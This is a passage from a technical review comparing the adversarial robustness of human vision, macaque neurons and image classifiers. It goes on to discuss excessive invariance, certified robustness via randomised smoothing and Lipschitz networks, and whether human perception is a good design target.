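*Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* reports a more direct test. In it, 38 people saw each photograph for only 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by high-contrast patterns to limit further processing, and then chose between two categories, such as cat and dog. The researchers made the perturbations by attacking ten networks at once, each with an added layer that imitated the eye's blur. The perturbations changed pixel values by up to 32 on a scale from 0 to 255.

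People made more mistakes with these perturbations than with the same ones turned upside down, which have the same strength but no longer line up with the picture. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, report an increase of 4 to 9 percentage points. They describe an experiment with the same design and numbers of participants as this one, so the data are probably the same.

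In another condition, neither answer was correct. People might see an aeroplane perturbed towards "dog" and have to choose between "cat" and "dog". They chose the target category more than half the time, so the perturbations did more than make the pictures harder to see.

The 2018 researchers reported that such images generally did not fool people who had unlimited time. This could mean that slower processing, which includes feedback between brain areas, makes people more robust. It could also mean that attacks on networks without feedback transfer poorly to a brain that has time to use feedback. Veerabadran and colleagues did find a small difference without a time limit. People confused cats and dogs in 13.5% of perturbed images, compared with 8.9% when the perturbation was upside down. They caution that such large perturbations may simply hide important parts of the animal.

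They then tested smaller perturbations, with limits from 2 to 16 out of 255. People saw two altered versions of the same picture side by side and took as long as they liked to decide which looked more like, say, a cat, even if the picture showed an omelette. In one experiment, the researchers altered the two versions towards different wrong categories. People's choices depended on which category the question named, which a simple difference in sharpness could not explain.

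Across three experiments, with nearly 400 people in each, people chose the version the networks favoured about 3 to 7 percentage points more often than chance. In the experiment with two wrong categories, they did so 52% of the time at the smallest limit. A network that had not been used to make the perturbations did so 85.3% of the time. Suppose the perturbation decides a share q of the choices and a coin flip decides the rest. The perturbation then gets its way in

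q + (1 − q)/2

of them. This gives q = 4% for people and about 71% for the network.

The bias is reliable, but the task is designed to reveal very weak effects. Both versions show the same object, so recognising it doesn't help people choose, and a faint cue can sway their choice. When people classified single images instead, they made relatively few errors even at a perturbation limit of 16, so the perturbations influenced the comparison without changing what people thought the picture showed.

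### Seeing a different animal

Perturbations made with adversarially trained networks can affect people much more. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, compared four versions of ResNet-50, one with ordinary training and three with adversarial training of different strengths. They showed each perturbed picture for 200 milliseconds and asked people to choose from nine animal categories.

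Gaziv and colleagues' main limit on image changes was 30 in the ℓ2 norm, which allows an average change of about 20 out of 255 per pixel value. The typical distance between two ImageNet photographs is about 130, and people can still recognise objects after random changes of size 30. But when the changes were generated using one of the robust networks, about 90% of people's answers no longer matched the original category. When the researchers aimed for a particular category, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with about 11% for guessing.

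Perturbations from the ordinary network had little effect at the same limit, as did blending in a photograph of the target animal. Varying the viewing time between 100 and 800 milliseconds made little difference, so the effect doesn't seem to depend on rushing people.

This is much closer to a change in what people perceive than the small bias in side-by-side comparisons, because people chose another category even though the original was an option. But if a perturbation gives a dog the visible features of a bird, "bird" may be a reasonable answer rather than a mistake. *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations* (Guo, Lee and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier work showing that an attacker with an ℓ2 limit above 20 can change people's answers just by pasting in another object.

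The perturbations were also larger than in standard robustness tests. A limit of ε on each of n pixel values allows an ℓ2 change of at most ε√n. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, √n is about 388, so the RobustBench limit of 4/255 for ImageNet allows an ℓ2 change of at most 6.1. The experiment's limit of 30 is about five times that. The experiment shows that people's answers can change within a range where they had seemed stable. It does not show that people would do badly at the limits used to rank networks.

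### Sensitive neurons and stable behaviour

Guo and colleagues found that much smaller perturbations can affect neurons in IT. They recorded from 21 sites in a macaque, where a site can pick up several neurons at once. Each day, they used a network model of the sites to compute perturbations, showed the perturbed images to the monkey, and updated the model with the new recordings. For each site, they measured

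s(ε) = average over images x of [ max over ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε of | r(x) − r(x + δ) | ] / σ

where r is the site's response and σ is the standard deviation of its responses to ordinary images. Dividing by σ makes it possible to compare neurons, which fire a certain number of times per second, with network units, whose activity has no natural scale.

The sites were about ten times less sensitive than units in an ordinary ResNet-50, but slightly more sensitive than units in two adversarially trained networks. They responded even to perturbations of size 1, although people could tell the perturbed images from the originals only 51% of the time, barely better than the 50% expected from guessing. On average, a perturbation of about size 4 made a site respond as strongly to an image from its least preferred category as to one from its most preferred.

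Guo and colleagues suggest two ways to reconcile this with people's apparently stable recognition. Recognition may be less robust than it seems, as Gaziv and colleagues later found for larger perturbations, or the brain may correct errors by combining signals from many neurons.

Averaging shows how the second explanation could work. Suppose a decision depends on the average activity of 100 neurons. If a perturbation designed for one neuron moves it by 2 standard deviations and leaves the others unchanged, the average moves by only 0.02. An attacker who knew how the brain makes the decision could instead look for a perturbation that moves every neuron by 0.1 in the same harmful direction. The average would then move by 0.1, five times as far, without any single neuron changing much. So even if behaviour is stable when single neurons are attacked, it might not survive an attack on the whole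 population.

Random variation in neurons' responses may also help make perception robust. *Neural Population Geometry Reveals the Role of Stochasticity in Robust Perception* (2021) examined artificial networks with neuron-like randomness. The representations of original and perturbed images overlapped, which makes a small shift harder to exploit. But the randomness involved a trade-off with accuracy on unaltered images.

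Brain scans suggest that activity across whole visual areas follows what people see. Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2018), in *Dissociable neural representations of adversarially perturbed images in convolutional neural networks and the human brain*, scanned three people as they viewed photographs, slightly perturbed copies that AlexNet misclassified, and noise-like images that AlexNet classified as the original objects. In early visual areas, how similar the activity was for the original and altered images largely matched how similar the images looked to people. The similarities in AlexNet's intermediate layers did not match its classifications in the same way. However, the perturbed copies had almost the same pixels as the photographs, so similar activity in early visual areas is unsurprising. The copies were also designed to fool AlexNet, so the experiment cannot show how the brain would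 respond to images designed to fool people.

There are good reasons to dispute the comparison between an IT site and a network unit. Guo and colleagues describe IT as only loosely equivalent to a network's last layer before the output. They also had full access to the networks but only an imperfect model of the neurons. This difference in access strengthens their conclusion, since better attacks could only show that the IT sites are more sensitive.

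A more basic problem is that the sensitivity of single units depends on how a code is distributed across them. If a perturbation shifts a two-unit code by (1, 1), each unit's response changes by 1. If the code's axes are rotated by 45 degrees, the same perturbation changes one unit's response by about 1.41 and the other's not at all. A linear read-out can make the same decisions from either code. Measurements of single units therefore cannot show whether a brain or a network recognises objects more robustly.

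### When an attack changes the correct answer

Tests of robust accuracy assume that the original label stays correct after the attack. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, found that this isn't always true, even on CIFAR-10 at the standard limit of 8/255. They had set out to predict how much robustness would improve with larger networks and more training data. For ideal artificial training images, one of their formulas for the loss on test images was

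L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

where N is the number of parameters in the network, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants fitted to the results. As N and D grow, the first two terms shrink towards zero, but E remains. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that robust accuracy would level off at about 90%.

Bartoldson and colleagues' best network reached 73.71% under AutoAttack, only slightly below the best result in Bunzel's 2026 comparison. They estimate that matching human performance with existing methods would take about 10³⁰ calculations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 advanced processors. Training their best network took a little over 10²¹ calculations, so the predicted plateau is an extrapolation very far beyond anything they tested.

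To see how people would do, three members of the team labelled the 2,629 attacked images that the best network had misclassified. Assuming they would have labelled the other 7,371 correctly, their average accuracy on the whole test set would be 90.46%. This is close to the predicted plateau, but the figure comes from only three people, all involved in the research. The attack also didn't cause all their errors. They mislabelled about 36% of the attacked images, but the reported drop in accuracy implies that they also mislabelled more than a tenth of the unattacked versions.

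Bartoldson and colleagues also asked GPT-4 to label the images. They counted an image as valid if at least two of the four judges gave the original label, or if one person gave it with high confidence. This rule made 727 of the attacked images invalid. Some showed no clear object, but for 39% of the invalid images, most people gave the same wrong answer as the network. Leaving out the invalid images raised the network's accuracy to 79.49% and estimated human accuracy to 96.46%. Incorrect labels therefore explain some of the network's errors, but a gap of about 17 percentage points remains.

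The set of invalid images probably also depends on the network under attack. Gaziv and colleagues' results suggest that attacks on a fragile network would rarely change what people see, but attacks on an even more robust one might do so more often. A fixed list of images to exclude would therefore not work for every network.

### Noise, blur and other damage

Researchers can test the corruption robustness of people and networks on the same images, because the corruptions aren't tailored to a particular viewer. In 2021, Geirhos and colleagues found that the best networks approached human accuracy on distorted images but made different errors. According to Veerabadran and colleagues, the gap narrows as networks and training sets grow, until machines do better than people on some kinds of noise.

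Equal accuracy can hide large differences. Suppose a person and a network each classify 80% of the images correctly. If their errors are unrelated, they will both be right or both be wrong on

0.8² + 0.2² = 68%

of the images. Only agreement above 68% suggests that they find the same images difficult. If they matched on 84%, they would be halfway between unrelated errors and perfect agreement.

Jaini and colleagues found that newer models such as Imagen make more human-like errors but do not close this gap. The more accurate ViT-22B made less human-like errors, so a network can classify damaged images well without making errors on the same images as people do.

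### An unequal contest

Attacks on networks are computed from the networks' own weights, whereas people have only seen perturbations that were made for something else and happened to transfer. To measure the sensitivity of each artificial unit, for example, Guo and colleagues ran 100 separate searches of 250 steps and took the best result.

A fairer comparison tests people and a network on perturbations designed for a different network. The 52% and 85.3% that Veerabadran and colleagues reported come from such a test, and suggest that people are much more robust than ordinary networks. The gap is smaller for adversarially trained networks. Gaziv and colleagues compared people with a second copy of the robust network, trained from a different starting point, and found that it took about twice as much perturbation to disrupt people to the same degree. Even this comparison favours people, because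 the second copy had the same design and training method as the network under attack.

The limits of human eyesight may also explain some of people's resistance to adversarial images. Zhou and Firestone point out that the pattern added to the panda image can be too faint for a monitor to display, let alone for someone to see. People's failure to notice it is therefore weak evidence of which features they use to recognise pandas.

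A closer model of the brain would probably make attacks on people more effective. In Guo and colleagues' experiment, the effect of the smallest perturbations on the monkey's neurons grew 2.7-fold between the second and sixth days, as the model improved. In 2020, Yuan and colleagues used a network trained to match face-selective neurons in macaques to alter pictures. Veerabadran and colleagues report that both monkeys and people responded to these pictures as predicted, but the changes were easy to see. Guo and colleagues propose repeating their daily cycle with people's answers in place of neural recordings, which would test human recognition more directly. Until someone does this, human accuracy on attacks designed for networks is only an upper bound on human robustness, which may be much lower.

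## When is human perception the wrong design target?

Even if people are as robust as they seem, copying them could be a mistake for some purposes. A network can have too much of a human-like property, the correct answer may depend on something people cannot see, and there may be a more direct way to make a network robust. It is also hard to check whether a network has copied human perception.

### Too much invariance

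People recognise objects despite many changes to the image, but a classifier should not simply maximise this invariance, because it also has to respond to changes that affect the correct label. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) showed that ordinary networks already ignore too many of these changes.

Jacobsen and colleagues built an invertible network, which turns an image into an equally long list of numbers without losing any information. The classifier uses only some of these numbers, the class scores. They combined the class scores of one image with the remaining numbers of another, then ran the network backwards. The resulting picture looked like the second image but had exactly the class scores of the first. This worked for handwritten digits and for ImageNet photographs, on which the network was about as accurate as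 some standard ones. A gradient-based search produced similar images for an ordinary ResNet-152.

Jacobsen and colleagues blame the standard classification loss, which rewards a network for predicting the label but not for using all the evidence. They showed this by adding one pixel to each MNIST training digit, whose position indicated the label. A ResNet made no errors on the training images but misclassified 73.8% of the test digits, which lacked the extra pixel. An invertible network misclassified 57.1%, which fell to 34.7% when they also trained it to keep label information out of the numbers that the classifier ignores.

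A standard adversarial example changes a network's answer but not the correct one. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) studied the reverse, in which a small change alters the correct answer, as judged by people, but not the network's. They found that defences against standard adversarial examples can make this excessive invariance worse.

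In one example, changing 20 of the 784 pixels in an MNIST image turns a 3 into a 5. Suppose shifting the original 3 sideways by one pixel changes 60 pixels. A classifier that keeps its answer under every change of up to 60 pixels will recognise the shifted 3, but it will also label the 5 as a 3. If the limit is below 20 pixels, the classifier can label the 5 correctly but might misclassify the shifted 3. No limit can guarantee the right answer for both, because the 5 is closer to the original image than the shifted 3 is.

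Limits on the change to each pixel cause the same problem. If the background is 0 and the ink is 1, a limit of 0.4 lets an attacker fade the ink to 0.6 and draw new strokes at 0.4. A limit of 0.5 would let the attacker turn every digit into the same grey square.

### How often robust networks missed the change

To make such images automatically, Tramèr and colleagues took a digit and found the most similar training image of another class, allowing for small shifts and rotations. They altered the digit to resemble that image as closely as the limit permitted. One of the researchers also edited 50 digits by hand. Forty people labelled a mixture of altered and ordinary digits.

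An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of people agreed on the same new label. Among the automatic images, 55% succeeded when only some pixels changed, and the successful ones had 26 changed pixels on average. When every pixel could change, 21% succeeded at a limit of 0.3 and 37% at 0.4. Among the handmade images, 88% succeeded at 0.4.

The table shows how often the networks agreed with people's new labels on the successful images:

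| Network | A few pixels changed | Every pixel, up to 0.3 | Every pixel, up to 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 80% | 33% | 51% |
| Adversarial training, ℓ∞ limit of 0.3 | 56% | 0% | 16% |
| Adversarial training, ℓ2 limit of 2 | 27% | 5% | 19% |
| Binary-ABS, another robust design | 47% | 0% | 8% |

The undefended network agreed with people most often in every column. The figures for a limit of 0.3 are rough, because only about 20 of the 100 automatic images had clearly changed class. Some of the changes to the images were also larger than the networks were designed to resist.

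Another network was proven to keep at least 87% accuracy on MNIST under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. On the 100 automatic images made at that limit, it gave the original label 96% of the time but matched the label people gave only 63% of the time (60% in the paper's introduction). On the handmade images, it matched people's labels 12% of the time, about as often as guessing would. The proof is correct, but it assumes that the original label is still right after the change.

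This network could do well on ordinary test images because MNIST contains features that are more robust than the ones people use. For example, the number of bright pixels helps to identify an 8 and can still do so when each pixel changes by 0.4. Ilyas and colleagues found the opposite kind of feature, which is predictive but fragile.

Tramèr and colleagues also trained a series of networks against increasingly large perturbations. The larger the perturbations, the less often the networks agreed with people on the altered digits. Even networks trained with perturbation limits below 0.1 agreed with people less often than the undefended network did. Adding small shifts and rotations to the training improved agreement, but not to the level of the undefended network.

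MNIST is unusual because researchers can make networks resist very large changes to its simple images. The limits on changes to photographs are much smaller, so the problem is less visible there. But Bartoldson and colleagues found CIFAR-10 images that no longer fit their original label after changes at the standard limit.

A supporter of human-like vision can reply that these results count against norm balls rather than human perception. Human answers revealed the mistakes, and a network that changed its answer exactly when people did would make neither kind of error. This reply is right but hard to put into practice. Ideally, engineers would replace the pixel norm with a distance that always places images of the same class closer together than images of different classes. Tramèr and colleagues proved that building such a distance is as hard as solving the classification task, because anyone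 who had it and one labelled example of each class could classify any image by finding the nearest example. Engineers therefore can't build a perfect distance first and then use it to train a classifier, though an imperfect one could still be better than a pixel norm.

### Signals people cannot see

Human judgement is a poor standard when the correct label does not come from looking at the image. In *Prediction of cardiovascular risk factors from retinal fundus photographs via deep learning* (2018), Ryan Poplin and colleagues trained networks on photographs of the back of the eye, using labels from patients' records. Given one photograph of a man's eye and one of a woman's, the networks could tell which was which about 97% of the time. Doctors had not thought these photographs revealed a patient's sex.

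A network trained to reproduce doctors' guesses about patients' sex would probably do little better than chance, even though the photographs contain that information. This hardly matters for sex, which is already in the records, but it would matter a great deal if the signal doctors missed were an early sign of disease.

Training a network to ignore changes that people cannot see could also teach it to ignore a useful signal. A disease might raise the values of many pixels by 0.01, too little for a doctor to notice. A network could add up this evidence across the image. But if an attacker could reverse the change, adversarial training would teach the network not to use it, as with the weak features in the model of Tsipras and colleagues. Doctors could also overlook a stronger signal, such as a large but complicated pattern.

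The argument for keeping a human standard here is that doctors cannot check a signal they cannot see, and it might come from the camera or the clinic rather than the patient. In the digit experiment, the extra pixel predicted the label perfectly during training but was useless afterwards. A network restricted to features people use would have had to learn the digits. But researchers can look for such shortcuts by testing the network on patients from other hospitals, photographed with other cameras. If the signal still predicts the right answer there, people's inability to see it is a weak reason to discard it, especially in a hospital with little reason to fear attacks on its images.

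### Robustness without copying people

Randomised smoothing can guarantee robustness without any model of human vision. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) start with any classifier f and make many copies of an image x, adding different random noise to each. The noise in each pixel value follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The classifier labels every copy, and the most common label becomes the prediction.

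Let pA be the probability that f gives a noisy copy the winning label, and pB the probability of the runner-up. The winner cannot change under any perturbation whose ℓ2 norm is below

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the point below which a share p of a standard normal distribution lies. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, the certified radius is

R = (0.5/2) · (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64

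The worst case with two classes shows where the formula comes from. Cohen and colleagues proved that, for a given pA, the classifier that is easiest to attack has a flat boundary at right angles to the perturbation. If 90% of the noisy copies fall on the correct side, this boundary is 1.28 standard deviations from the image. With a standard deviation of 0.5, the attacker has to move the image by 0.64 to tie the vote.

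A radius of 0.64 is small. Spread evenly over a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, it changes each value by less than half of the smallest step in an 8-bit file. The RobustBench limit for ImageNet allows perturbations with an ℓ2 norm about ten times as large. The certificate also has other limits:

- **Correctness.** As Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a certificate shows that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. A confident mistake can have a large certified radius.
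- **Other changes.** Beyond R, some classifier with the same vote shares would change its answer, so the vote shares alone cannot guarantee more. Even a small shift or rotation of the picture can be far outside the radius.
- **Chance.** The method estimates the probabilities from a limited number of noisy copies. Cohen and colleagues accepted up to a 0.1% chance that a certificate was wrong.
- **Abstention.** The smoothed classifier gives no answer when the vote is too close, and an attacker can push an image towards a tie. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, it abstained 12% of the time with 100 noisy copies and 1% of the time with 10,000.

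Certification is also slow. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies of each image, which took 110 seconds for an ImageNet photograph. *RRISE* (2026) puts the time needed to certify 50,000 images this way at more than 1,500 hours on a graphics processor. Predicting without a certificate took only 0.15 seconds with 100 copies.

### How much can researchers certify?

Certified accuracy at a given radius is the share of test images that a classifier labels correctly with a certified radius at least that large. Certified accuracy on ImageNet has improved considerably. In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) use a diffusion model to remove most of the noise before classification. They also train the classifier on cases where the diffusion model's noise estimate is badly wrong.

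| Method | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1 | Radius 2 | Radius 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | 49% | 37% | 19% | 12% |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues, 2025 | 74% | 64% | 40% | 29% |

Hedayatnia and colleagues claim that their method gives the best results to date, but they tested it on only 100 ImageNet photographs. With so few, a score of 64% is uncertain by about 9 percentage points in either direction.

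The main alternative is a Lipschitz network, which is designed to limit how much its outputs can change when its input changes. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) describes Lipschitz networks and smoothing as the current leading approaches against ℓ2 perturbations. In a network with a Lipschitz constant of 1, the outputs never change by more than the input does. The certified ℓ2 radius is then the gap between the two highest class scores, divided by √2. If the two highest scores are 3 and 2, the radius is about 0.71.

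This guarantee needs no sampling and takes a single pass through the network, but the accuracy is lower. The best ImageNet network reported in *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) has 2 billion parameters. It labels 41.0% of unaltered photographs correctly and has a certified accuracy of 22.4% at radius 1.

These methods weaken the necessity claim because their proofs don't assume that the classifier uses human-like features, but the proofs don't show that certified classifiers lack such features either. To work well with smoothing, a classifier has to recognise objects through heavy noise, and Jaini and colleagues found that training with noise raised the shape bias of a ResNet-50. An engineer can therefore get certified robustness without measuring human vision, but the classifier may still learn some human-like features.

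The process also still depends on human judgement, since people supply the labels and researchers care about small ℓ2 changes largely because people ignore them. The certified MNIST network shows what can go wrong when nobody checks that people do ignore the changes. A human standard is also more useful for changes that these certificates don't cover, such as new viewpoints.

For some purposes, a neural network should be compared with another network, because comparing it with human perception would not answer the question. Nanda and colleagues give the example of a regulator who wants to know whether an updated model is still insensitive to the same input changes as the old one. They also suggest comparing the networks that control different cars, since the cars will have to interact on the road.

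### Do matching scores identify the mechanism?

Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues (2022) argue in *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision* that the usual scores cannot show whether a network has copied human vision. A network may predict brain activity or human errors well without using the features people use. They want researchers to run experiments that change one feature at a time, and argue that networks explain almost none of the results of such experiments in psychology.

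A person who identifies objects by shape and a network that identifies them by texture will give the same answers on a test where every cat has fur and every bus has smooth paint. The test would have to include smooth cats or furry buses to reveal the difference.

Even scores that test for shared invariances depend on which altered images researchers choose. In Nanda and colleagues' basic test, two adversarially trained networks matched closely. But the scores fell below 0.1 when the researchers searched for images that the first network represented much like the originals and the second represented as differently as possible.

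Other researchers have replied to Bowers and colleagues. *Neither hype nor gloom do DNNs justice* (2023) holds that a successful model has to explain and predict both controlled experiments and observational data. On this view, a good score on a large set of natural images is necessary but not sufficient. *Fixing the problems of deep neural networks will require better training data* (2023) treats the mismatch between networks and people as a problem that researchers can fix with better training data and learning algorithms. *MindSet* (2024) provides a toolbox for testing networks on important psychological experiments.

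The replies make a good case for continuing to use networks to study vision, but they do not solve the problem for engineers. Shao and colleagues found that reliance on the human frequency channel was correlated with robustness in brain-guided networks but did not make other networks robust. Engineers can therefore use a matching score to decide what to try, but they need an intervention to show whether it improves robustness.

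The debate is partly about whether networks explain human vision, which is the question Bowers and colleagues ask. An engineer may care only about reliable answers. A network that achieves robustness differently from people would be a poor theory of human vision but could still be a good product.

### Decisions, codes and learning conditions

How much these problems matter depends on what a designer wants to copy from people.

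**Human decisions** are the answers people give, including their answers to altered images. Copying them directly addresses excessive invariance, because people notice when a 3 has become a 5. Copying them is a bad idea when the label depends on something people cannot see. Matching scores are less of a problem here because the goal is agreement, whatever the mechanism. But the test has to include unusual and altered images, or the agreement may not extend to them.

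**Internal codes** are patterns of activity measured in a brain or inferred from a person's judgements. Bowers and colleagues' criticism applies most strongly to these, because a network can match the patterns for the wrong reasons. Designers can also make a network's code more invariant than the brain's code, which keeps information about position and pose. A code limited to what the human visual system represents could lose a medical signal that the eye does not detect.

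**Learning conditions** are the images and experiences from which vision develops. A designer who copies them can test robustness directly, without a score showing that the network has become human-like. But these conditions may hide useful information. Lu and colleagues' infant-like training removes weak patterns from early images, which may help with photographs of everyday objects but could be harmful for medical scans. Some versions of shape-biased training also reduced accuracy on ordinary photographs.

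If the only aim is to resist small perturbations within a fixed norm, a designer may not need to copy anything from human perception beyond the labels, because adversarial training and smoothing already address that aim directly. Copying human perception is more useful when the network must also handle changes that nobody can describe with a norm, and when people can see what the correct answer depends on.
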